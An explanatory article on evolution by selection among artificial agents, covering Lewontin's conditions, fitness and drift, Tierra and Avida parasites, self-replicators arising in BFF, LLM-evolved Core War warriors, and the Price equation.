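# Selection among artificial agents that replicate, vary and compete

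## What does it take for artificial agents to evolve?

Artificial evolution is evolution in populations of things that people have built, such as computer programs, robot controllers, neural networks and, more recently, agents that run on large language models. A population evolves when its make-up changes from one generation of copies to the next. It evolves by natural selection when this happens because some variants leave more copies than others. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out how a machine could build copies of itself and pass its mutations on to them, as Taylor recounts in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2014). In 1991 Thomas Ray described Tierra, a block of computer memory in which self-copying programs mutated and competed for space. Biologists use such systems to study evolution under controlled conditions, and engineers use them to breed designs.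 Researchers still disagree about whether AI systems might soon evolve outside human control, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry continue that debate in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

### Lewontin's three conditions

The requirements for evolution that biologists cite most often come from *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). How much parents contribute to future generations is correlated with how much their offspring contribute (heredity). The population will change while all three hold.

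The principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it could be cultural or genetic. They also do not require scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the total keeps growing, even though neither takes anything from the other.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, relaxed the requirements further. Fitness need not be heritable if a trait associated with it is. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproductive success after that. Offspring need not be exact copies of their parents, as long as they resemble them more than they resemble randomly chosen individuals. Variation may be biased in a useful direction, and a human breeder may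 do the selecting. These allowances matter for software, where a designer often introduces the mutations and someone often chooses what reproduces.

*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* makes the more radical argument, based on simulations, that selection can act on entities that interact with their environment but never copy themselves. The populations discussed below all reproduce, so Lewontin's conditions are adequate for them.

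### What software can inherit

The conditions for evolution are easy to meet in a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest way to do so, which is to replicate a data structure by copying it in memory and introduce variation by randomly changing some of its elements. The contents of the data structure differ between systems. In Tierra, it held the program's own code.

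A neural network has an architecture, laid down in source code, and weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network can do its task. Designers can choose which of these offspring inherit. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024), they inherited the code but not the weights. Each of the 1,000 networks had a genotype of 100 bits, which a separate network translated into Python code. The new network then trained, from random weights, to recognise handwritten digits and copy strings of bits at the same time. Its accuracy on the digits, compared with the population's average, set its expected number of offspring. It produced them by copying its own genotype, and each copying mistake was a mutation. The mutation rate could therefore evolve, whereas most evolutionary software adds mutations from outside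 at a rate the programmer picks.

Weights can also pass from one AI agent to its successors. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) list adapters (small sets of extra weights that developers attach to a finished model) among the things that might persist, along with prompts, memories, tools and code. They name fine-tuning and model merging as sources of variation.

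An agent can also inherit only its system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before any task. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Whenever an agent dropped out, Claude was instructed to write a variation of a surviving agent's prompt, which was given to a new agent.

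In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects variation to move even further from random mutation. Once AI systems design their own successors, a descendant may have little in common with its parent. By Godfrey-Smith's comparative standard, selection can still work on whatever carries over, but a trait that every redesign scrambles will not build up, however much it helps the agents that have it.

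### Fitness, and how fast a small advantage spreads

An agent's fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants it leaves, relative to others in the population. Fitness uses the expected number because the actual number also depends on luck. An agent wiped out by a power cut, for example, was not less fit for that reason. For a fair comparison, copies must also be counted over the same period for every agent. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every two days. Every individual has exactly two offspring, but the faster type takes over because it reproduces more often.

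Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the standard rule for asexual reproduction, which fits most software. If a variant makes up a share *p* of the population and has fitness *w*, and the population's mean fitness is *w̄*, its expected share in the next generation is

*p′ = p × w / w̄*

Suppose a variant leaves 1.1 copies for every 1.0 of its rival and starts at 1% of the population. Mean fitness is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.001, so after one generation the variant's share is 0.011 / 1.001, or about 1.1%. It is easier to follow the odds, the ratio of the variant's share to the rival's. Mean fitness divides both shares and cancels out, which leaves a simple rule: each generation multiplies the odds by 1.1. They start at 1 to 99 and are even when 1.1 multiplied by itself *t* times equals 99. That gives

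*t = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48*

The variant therefore reaches 10% of the population after about 25 generations, 50% after 48, and 99% after 96. Its share follows an S-shaped curve over time, while the logarithm of its odds rises in a straight line. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recommend that logarithm as the best scale in most cases for competing microbes, because their relative abundance typically follows the same S-shaped curve.

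Only the ratio of the two types' copying rates matters in this calculation. Rates of 2.2 and 2.0 copies would give the same 48 generations. So would rates of 0.55 and 0.5, although the whole population would then shrink towards extinction as the better variant spread through it.

### Drift, mutation bias and learning

The calculation leaves out chance. In a population of 100, a share of 1% is a single agent, which may well leave no copies. Smith and colleagues give the classic estimate that a lone mutant with a small advantage *s* escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2*s*. For an advantage of 0.1 that is roughly one in five, so the better variant usually disappears. In a population of a million, where 1% is 10,000 agents, the risk of early extinction is negligible.

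Drift is change in a population's make-up caused by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large sample will closely match the urn's proportions, but a small one may not, and over repeated draws the proportions change at random. On the account the entry sets out, heritable differences between individuals affect who reproduces in selection but not in drift.

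Pilgrim and colleagues measured how many lineages a small population loses by chance. They ran a neutral version of their experiment in which no answer earned or lost anything. Each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages were left. So the loss of most lineages is poor evidence of selection when a population is this small.

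The neutral runs were also meant to detect mutation bias, which is change that arises because the copying process itself favours some variants. In a market that fined wrong answers, the agents' accuracy rose from 37% to 94%, but selection may not explain all of that rise, because accuracy also rose in the neutral runs, from 38% to 67%. Claude may tend to make a prompt more elaborate when told to vary it, and more elaborate prompts may lead to more careful arithmetic. With ten runs the neutral rise was not statistically significant, so the experiment neither establishes a bias nor rules one out. The gap between the two final figures, 94% and 67%, is a safer measure of selection, and it was significant. Repeated runs also help to distinguish bias from drift, since a bias should push all the runs in the same direction, while drift should push them in different directions.

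Learning is change within one agent's lifetime. It counts towards evolution only if copies inherit the result or if it affects how many copies the agent leaves. Shvartzman and Ram's networks learned a great deal, but each new network began from random weights. Only the architecture and training settings could evolve, and with them how well a network would learn. Pilgrim and colleagues removed learning entirely by giving their agents no memory or feedback. No individual improved, so the population changed only through changes in its membership.

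The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026) that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits, which biological organisms mostly cannot do. If an agent keeps notes on what works and its copies start with those notes, what the parent learned becomes a source of heritable variation.

### Explicit and implicit fitness

Researchers can make some agents leave more copies than others in two ways. The first is an explicit fitness function, a score set by an experimenter that determines which agents the system copies. Lehman and colleagues compare it to horse breeding. For example, an engineer who wants a legged robot to walk stably might measure how far it walks under each controller before it falls, then breed from the controllers that took it farthest. In Harris's model, the score is the amount of computing resources that people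 allot to a program's descendants, whether they judge by a fixed test or by their own impressions.

Implicit fitness is success in persisting and copying oneself in an environment where nobody assigns a score. Digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer and can mutate, usually have this kind of fitness. They compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves before they lose their place are fitter by that fact alone.

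Ray thought this difference was decisive. In a passage that Taylor quotes, he wrote that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection" because organisms under it are not free to discover ways of exploiting one another that the programmer never thought of. Taylor is more cautious, arguing that self-copying does not by itself open up new kinds of interaction. Tierra's programs could run each other's code only because Ray's programming language let them. Explicit fitness scores remain the norm. *Genesis* (2026), which presents a platform for evolution without a fitness function, states that virtually every algorithm in evolutionary computation assumes one.

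Many systems mix explicit and implicit fitness. In embodied evolution, where robots breed with other robots they encounter, a controller may score well on its assigned task but leave few descendants because it rarely meets a partner. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) notes that the task and the environment can create opposing selection pressures. The arithmetic market belongs on the explicit side because Pilgrim and colleagues wrote both the payment rule and the copying rule, although fitness there looks implicit because agents earn money or go bankrupt. They concede that the design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function.

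Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a related distinction for AI systems in a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people do not control reproduction.

### Cooperation and defection

So far each agent's success has depended mainly on its own traits, but often it also depends on what other agents do. An agent cooperates when it gives something up to benefit another, and defects when it benefits from others' cooperation without giving anything up itself. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two agents meet once, and each can give up *c* = 1 to provide the other with a benefit of *b* = 3, without knowing what the other will do.

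| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting gives an agent a payoff 1 higher than cooperating would, whatever its partner does. Yet two agents who both defect get 0 each, when they would get 2 each if both cooperated. In an evolving population, each agent plays the move it inherited without having to reason about payoffs, and agents with higher payoffs leave more copies.

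In a well-mixed population, where partners are drawn at random, defectors outcompete cooperators. If a fraction *x* of the agents cooperate, a cooperator earns 3*x* − 1 on average and a defector earns 3*x*. The defector's advantage is 1 at every value of *x*, so selection drives cooperators toward extinction.

Assortment, the tendency of agents of the same type to meet more often than chance would predict, changes this calculation because more of the benefits then go to other cooperators. Agents are interdependent when the reproduction of one depends on the behaviour or fate of another. The prisoner's dilemma makes agents interdependent by design, since a partner's move changes an agent's payoff. Lewontin's two strains in surplus broth are not interdependent. The arithmetic agents fall somewhere in between. They never trade or communicate, but in the market runs an agent could leave a copy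 only after another had gone bankrupt.

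## What happens when self-replicating programs are left to compete?

Self-replicating programs in the same computer can often run each other's code, overwrite it, or divert the processor that runs it. Because of these interactions, the fastest copier may not take over, as it would if programs competed only for memory and processor time. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in man-made systems, have watched these interactions evolve since around 1990.

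### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, began each run of Tierra with one hand-written program in a "soup" of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. This ancestor was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. It found the addresses of its beginning and end, subtracted them to get its length, reserved a free block of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. It then issued a command to divide, which started the copy running as a separate program. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer, partly to prevent evolved programs from spreading to real machines as viruses.

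Tierra's operating system gave each program in turn a short slice of processor time. Once programs filled about 80% of the soup, the system began to delete them from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom and moved up when they caused errors, so badly flawed ones tended to be deleted early. The system also flipped bits at random, usually one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's copies carried a new mutation.

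A program could write only to its own block and the block it had reserved for its copy, but it could read and run code anywhere. To jump to a routine, it specified a short pattern of ones and zeros, and the system searched in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern. If the nearest match was inside a neighbour, the program ran the neighbour's code.

Because of this rule, one mutation was enough to produce a parasite. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If the third digit of the first pattern flipped, the program treated that point as its end and measured its length as 45 instructions. It then copied only those 45, so its offspring had no copying routine and could not reproduce alone. When the offspring was near a complete program, its call for the routine reached the neighbour's version, which it ran on its own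 processor time. The host lost nothing directly, but it now had a competitor with little more than half as much code to copy.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, but they did not wipe out their hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, and the system deleted these parasites because their failed calls counted as errors. The hosts then recovered and the cycle began again, much like the cycles of predator and prey populations in nature.

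Hosts also evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two hosts of a 79-instruction type, the parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. A later parasite, 51 instructions long, could persist alongside the same hosts.

Other programs, called hyperparasites, exploited the parasites. One hyperparasite differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite used its copying routine, the hyperparasite never returned control, and it replaced the parasite's stored location and size with its own. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyperparasite. Hyperparasites drove parasites to extinction, leaving populations of closely related programs.

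In those populations Ray found 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control back to it. He called this cooperation and thought it had been able to evolve because the programs were closely related. Cooperating seems to have let the programs be shorter. Ray reports no disadvantage to the neighbour that passed control back, so both programs may have benefited without either giving anything up. Programs of 27 instructions eventually settled between the cooperating programs and captured control as it passed. Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that the programs kept finding ways to exploit each other.

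### Avida

Avida is a later platform that gives each digital organism private memory, so organisms cannot use each other's code as they did in Tierra. Researchers can also reward organisms with extra processor time for doing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used these rewards to study how evolution builds a trait that needs many parts.

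The ancestral program had 50 instructions and could replicate but not calculate. Organisms could gain processor time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The instruction set included only one logic operation, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so organisms had to build the other functions from it. The hardest function, EQU, gives 1 wherever two inputs agree and takes at least five NAND operations. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

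Each function an organism performed multiplied its supply of processor time, by 2 for the easiest functions and by 32 for EQU. The factors compounded, so an organism that performed all nine functions received 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, times as much processor time as one of equal length that performed none.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one of them, Lenski and colleagues traced every mutation on the line of descent from the ancestor to the first organism that could perform EQU, which appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU was among the most harmful. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, the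 organism lost the ability, so the harmful mutation was necessary on this particular route.

The new function also reused existing instructions. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and 35 of them were essential to EQU. Simpler functions already depended on 22 of those 35.

Lenski and colleagues then stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions at a time. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%), so no single simpler function was essential, but rewarding some of them was. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) summarises the earlier work as showing that the most complex functions emerged only when selection also favoured simpler ones. The experiment is good evidence that mutation and selection can assemble a complicated function without foresight. Because the researchers had set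 up a graded series of rewards leading towards that function, it is weaker evidence that this will happen without such help.

Zaman and colleagues removed the extra reward for harder logic functions and added parasites. A host had to perform at least one function to obtain resources. A parasite could infect any host with which it shared a function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor cycles. The function EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them.

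Zaman and colleagues reject an escalating arms race as a sufficient explanation for why hosts evolved harder functions. A harder function gave no general protection, since a parasite needed only to perform the same function to infect the host. Hosts could in principle have switched between the two easiest functions forever, but individual parasites came to perform four or five functions while most hosts performed one. A host that returned to an old function therefore met parasites that could still infect it. Hosts could escape only by performing a function the parasites had not met before, which was usually harder because there were few easy functions.

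The researchers tested this explanation by removing the parasites' variety. They kept one resistant host mutant, then one parasite mutant able to infect it, and so on. Host complexity ended no higher than in populations without parasites. They also exposed hosts to a fixed mixture of evolved parasites, and to a recording of how the mixture had changed in an earlier run. Both treatments raised complexity, but by less than parasites that could evolve in response to the hosts. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up much simpler than those that kept theirs.

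Other researchers have used Avida to study altruism and the division of labour within groups.

### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski's team both started with a program that could copy itself, but such programs can also arise by chance. The computer scientist John Koza found self-replicating programs by random search in the language Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether replicators would also arise when random programs repeatedly ran and altered one another.

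The experiment started with a soup of 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. The strings were programs in BFF, a tiny language in which ten of the 256 byte values are instructions and the rest do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the system paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes and ran it. The code could change any part of the joined string, including itself. The system then cut the string in half and returned both halves to the soup. It never created or deleted a program, so a program could spread only by overwriting others.

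Self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in about 40% of 1,000 runs, and about as often without random mutation. When the researchers planted a working replicator at the start, 22% of runs ended in a takeover within 128 epochs. Without a planted replicator, only 3 of 1,000 runs did. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other, rather than from mutation or chance in the starting strings.

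A follow-up from the same Google team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), revised that conclusion. In 2024 the researchers could detect replicators only once they had spread, when the soup suddenly became easy to compress. For the follow-up, they developed a test for individual programs, which let them measure when the first replicator appeared. Interacting programs produced one after about 5 million programs tested, on average. Generating programs at random took 29 million when all byte values were equally likely, but only 450,000 when half of the bytes were instructions. The average fell to 94,000 when the researchers also made it easier for a program to line up its copy with the string next to it.

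The adjusted mixtures were designed with knowledge of how BFF works, so they were not blind searches. Even so, they show that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find a replicator. Either interaction or mutation alone is enough to produce the first one. Selection between replicators can begin only after that, and it requires interaction because a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite.

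Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw replicators take over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none arose, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the team could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. A variant allowed one of 25 bytes, but that did not arise either. Replicators planted by hand spread readily in both versions of SUBLEQ. The length of the shortest replicator probably matters a lot, although the researchers doubt that it is the only factor.

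On a simulated Z80, a real processor design, one kind of replicator often replaced another. The first replicators to spread usually copied themselves through the processor's stack, an area for temporary storage, and several versions coexisted. Later, the grid filled with programs that used the Z80's built-in commands for copying whole blocks of memory.

### Core War with a language model

Core War, a programming game from 1984, also puts programs in a shared memory, typically a ring of 8,000 cells. The programs, called warriors, can overwrite any cell. A warrior kills a rival process by placing an invalid instruction where that process is about to run, and the last warrior running wins. Ray doubted that such programs could evolve, because nearly every random change to ordinary machine code is fatal and Core War's language has about 100 billion possible instructions, counting the numbers attached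 to each one. He designed a language of 32 instructions for Tierra to avoid this problem.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) kept Core War's language but replaced random mutation with a language model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini a short manual and told it to try to improve existing warriors by modifying them. In each round, the system evolved a new warrior against all the previous champions, and the winner joined the opposition in later rounds. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must continually adapt just to keep pace with their rivals.

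The score rewarded both survival and killing. A battle between two warriors offered two points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors alive at each moment shared the points for that moment. If one died halfway through, it finished with 0.5 points and its rival with 1.5. Warriors could copy themselves during a battle, but the score, an explicit fitness function, determined which ones the language model would modify next.

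Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors in single rounds, each against one of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones. But they were narrow specialists, and the average one beat or tied with only 27.9%.

Repeated rounds made the warriors more versatile. Across 96 series of rounds, each with a different starting warrior, the champions gradually did better against human-written warriors they had not faced before. One champion, presented as an example, beat or tied 84.5% of them. Champions from separate series also came to behave more alike, while their code remained as varied as before. Biologists call this convergent evolution, as when different lineages evolve wings through different genetic changes. The convergence was weak and appeared only in the average over many series.

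Circular contests, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, also fell by 77% when warriors had to face champions from the last ten rounds instead of only the last one. The parasites in Avida had a similar effect on their hosts, since they kept old solutions from working again. But old champions in Digital Red Queen never adapt. Each new champion also changes the opposition less than the one before, so change slows in later rounds partly because of the design. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at once as a next step.

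### Neural networks in a larger world

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which no score determined which agents reproduced. Each agent lived on a grid and was controlled by a small neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers. Agents had to gather water, energy and biomass, the material needed to make offspring. An agent with enough to spare could produce a child, which inherited its parent's network with small random changes. No agent learned during its life or received any reward. The largest worlds had over a million cells and supported more than 60,000 agents.

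In one set of experiments, water covered one side of the map and dry land the other. Early agents wandered ashore, could not find their way back and died. Their biomass stayed on land, until the water held too little to sustain the population. Any agent that could fetch biomass from the land and return would have a rich supply to itself. The researchers called this behaviour mining and recorded it whenever the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak.

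Agents with a built-in compass evolved mining far more reliably than agents without one. The size of the world also mattered. The table gives the results for agents with a compass, with four runs at each world size.

| Side of the grid, in cells | Starting agents | Runs with mining | Runs ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 |
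| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 |

Four runs per size are few, so Bejjani and colleagues added 192 runs at two of the sizes. Allowing for the compass, populations in the 128-cell worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the 512-cell worlds. Mining arose in the 512-cell worlds at about six times the rate in the 128-cell worlds.

Much of the difference comes from drift, which is stronger in small populations. A large population also produces more mutations, so a useful one is more likely to appear. Aaron Walsman, who leads the project, said that with more agents "you're less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on" (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, an article from Walsman's institute).

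The team also let agents attack each other in a world covered by water. In the 512-cell worlds, agents that could see the cells around them attacked about a third as often as agents that could not, but made about twice as many kills per attack. This may reflect skilled predation, but the comparison is uncertain because blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where an attack was likely to hit something, and their kill rates varied widely between runs.

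### Why parasites keep appearing

Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that the emergence of parasites in evolving replicating systems "appears to be inevitable", and that parasites arise readily both in models and in laboratory experiments. Tierra suggests some reasons why. A program that leaves part of its copying to others needs less code and time. Losing a routine is also much easier than inventing one, since a single flipped bit produced parasites in the ancestor's line. And as a replicator spreads, it fills its surroundings with the machinery that parasites need.

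Parasites still need some means of exploiting other programs, such as the shared code in Tierra. Programs in Avida have private memory, so Zaman's team relied on an infection rule that specified what a parasite needed and how much it took. Their results therefore concern how parasites affect hosts, and give no evidence that parasites will arise. How much programs exploit each other also depends on the drawbacks of doing so. In *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), machine-code programs that shared a limited energy supply came to steal very little.

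Parasites may help keep a population diverse. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host and no mutation. After 30 million instructions, eight sizes remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite. He likened the parasite to a keystone species, one whose presence keeps many others from disappearing. He reports one run of each kind, so the comparison only suggests an effect, but it fits the Avida result in which parasites made a common type of host vulnerable and gave rarer types a chance to spread.

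### What the designers decided

Parasites evolved in Tierra without Ray programming them, but his settings affected how much parasitism occurred. The operating system could allocate processor time to favour small programs, large programs or neither. Small parasites proliferated when it favoured small programs, and Ray studied ecological relationships in detail only in those conditions. When it favoured large programs, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, though in one run they exceeded 23,000.

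Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found the same sensitivity in Forth. One instruction set produced replicators when programs interacted in pairs. When the team adapted it to a single long strip of memory, no replicators arose, although one inserted by hand took over the strip. The team had to devise different instructions for that setting. In the grid worlds, the designers decided whether agents had a compass, what they needed to reproduce and how much damage an attack did.

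Such choices limit the conclusions an experiment can support, even though nobody scripted the hyperparasite or the mining expeditions. The finding that large populations are less prone to accidental extinction follows from how chance works and should hold widely. But a figure such as 40% of runs, or 17 populations out of 50, comes from one language with one set of rules, and there is little reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

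### Does complexity keep growing?

Ray hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of many kinds of animals more than 500 million years ago. He described Tierra's evolution as open-ended, meaning it could keep producing new structures its designer had not planned. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, however, call its dynamics limited but interesting.

Ray's longest runs support the more cautious reading. They lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, and Ray divided processor time so that no program size had an advantage. Programs stayed about as long as the ancestor for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another one or two million, the population shifted to programs 400 to 800 instructions long. Ray had not seen such populations shift again to much larger programs and thrive.

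Two populations died out soon after their most common programs grew beyond that range. Ray suspected that copying errors were the cause. At one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, a program of 1,000 instructions picks up between 0.4 and 1 new mutation each time it is copied, compared with less than 0.1 for the ancestor. Longer programs can hold more functions, but they need more accurate copying to preserve them.

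Researchers also disagree about why complexity increases when it does. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the trend to a drunkard's walk. A drunk who staggers at random outside a pub will eventually reach the kerb, because the pub wall blocks the other direction. Likewise, if organisms begin about as simple as they can be, random change can only raise their average complexity, even if selection does not favour it. Zaman and colleagues found that both random change and selection played a part. Hosts without parasites became slightly more complex, as Gould's account predicts, and hosts with parasites became far more complex.

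Their scale, however, had only nine functions and ended at EQU, so measured complexity could not rise above five NAND operations, even if evolution could have gone further with more functions. The measure that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used compares how varied the bytes in a soup are with how far the soup can be compressed. It jumps when one program fills the soup with copies of itself, so it detects takeovers well, but it is a poor guide to whether the replicators become more elaborate afterwards. For that, the team relied mostly on individual examples, such as the succession on the Z80.

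Composition, in which evolution joins working parts into larger wholes, is one proposed route to unlimited growth. Knierim and colleagues tested whether BFF's first replicators arose that way by cancelling interactions that built up long histories of joined fragments. Replicators still appeared, but they could no longer take over the soup. The researchers still think that recombination, the exchange of genetic material between organisms, is a powerful source of novelty in biology. However, they no longer consider the pairing of programs in BFF a good model of it, and describe finding a better one as an open problem.

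## Does selection always make a population fitter?

Selection spreads the variants that leave the most copies, and this often raises a population's mean fitness over time. But errors in copying can lower mean fitness faster than selection raises it. Ray suspected that such errors were why two of his Tierra populations died out after their programs grew long. An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates the effect of selection from the effect of copying errors.

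Mean fitness here is the average copying rate of the agents in a population. It can rise while the population stays the same size, because a shortage of space may cut the numbers of every type by the same factor.

### The Price equation

Suppose each type of agent, *i*, makes up a share *pᵢ* of the population, has fitness *wᵢ*, and has a measurable trait *zᵢ*, such as the length of its program. The trait's mean across the population, *z̄*, is the sum of *pᵢzᵢ* over all types. Harris derives the equation by following this mean through one generation.

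Type *i* produces a share *pᵢwᵢ/w̄* of the next generation, where *w̄* is mean fitness. Its copies may not resemble it exactly, so let *zᵢ′* be the average value of the trait among them. The new mean is then

*z̄′ = Σ (pᵢwᵢ/w̄) zᵢ′*

where Σ means adding up over all types. Now write *zᵢ′* as the parent's value plus the change in copying, *zᵢ + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)*, and subtract the old mean:

*z̄′ − z̄ = Σ (pᵢwᵢ/w̄ − pᵢ) zᵢ + Σ (pᵢwᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)*

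The first sum multiplies each type's trait by the share that the type gained or lost. That is the same as the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by mean fitness, which gives the usual form of the Price equation:

*z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + Σ (pᵢwᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)*

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The rest is the transmission term, the average difference in the trait between copies and their parents, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

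The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population (and, with suitable changes, for a population of groups). It can't predict a change without the fitnesses and the effects of copying, but it does show how much of a change came from selection and how much from transmission. In the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, the selection term was zero on average, so any systematic rise in accuracy must have come through transmission.

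The trait can also be fitness itself. In a population where half the agents have fitness 2 and half have fitness 1, mean fitness is 1.5, and the fitter type produces two thirds of the next generation. If every copy is perfect, mean fitness rises to 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3, or about 1.67. But if half the copies of the fitter type degrade into the less fit type, the fitter type makes up only a third of the new generation, and the mean falls to 1.33. The selection term is still +0.17, but the transmission term is −0.33.

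If this goes on, the fitter type's share falls from a half to a third, then a quarter, then a fifth. It makes two copies for every one its rival makes, but only one of the two is sound, so it leaves no more agents like itself than the rival does, and its faulty copies add to the rival's numbers. If only a tenth of its copies degrade, the fitter type settles at 80% of the population. Selection then raises mean fitness to 1.8, though it cannot raise it to 2.

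### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Harris obtains a version of it from the Price equation by making fitness the trait and assuming that there is no mutation. The transmission term is then zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

*w̄′ − w̄ = Var(w)/w̄*

In the example, the variance in fitness is 0.25, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 1.5 gives the rise of 0.17. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness cannot fall. It keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remains, then stops because there is no variance left.

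This version also assumes that each type's fitness stays the same as the population changes, which is false in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that half the agents cooperate and that every agent leaves two copies plus its payoff from the game. As before, cooperating adds 3 to the partner's payoff and subtracts 1 from the cooperator's. In a well-mixed population, cooperators have fitness 2.5 and defectors 3.5, with a mean of 3. After one round of perfect copying, cooperators make up about 42% of the population. If each type's fitness had stayed the same, this shift would have raised mean fitness by 0.08. But every agent now meets fewer cooperators and so leaves 0.25 fewer copies, and mean fitness falls to 2.83.

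Biologists have long debated how to apply Fisher's theorem. On the modern reading, it covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that natural selection causes by altering gene frequencies. The prisoner's dilemma is consistent with this reading, because that part is positive even though mean fitness falls.

### Survival of the flattest

Mutation can also change which type wins. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape, in which each point is a genotype and the height of the ground is its fitness. Harris models a peak in this landscape as a bell-shaped hill with height *f* and width *s*, and mutation as a random step of typical size *σ* in each of *d* dimensions. A population living on the peak eventually grows by a constant factor per generation:

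*λ = f × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)*, with *ν = σ²/s²*

The number *ν* measures the size of the mutations relative to the width of the peak. When it is large, many offspring land far down the slopes, and the population grows much more slowly than its best members reproduce.

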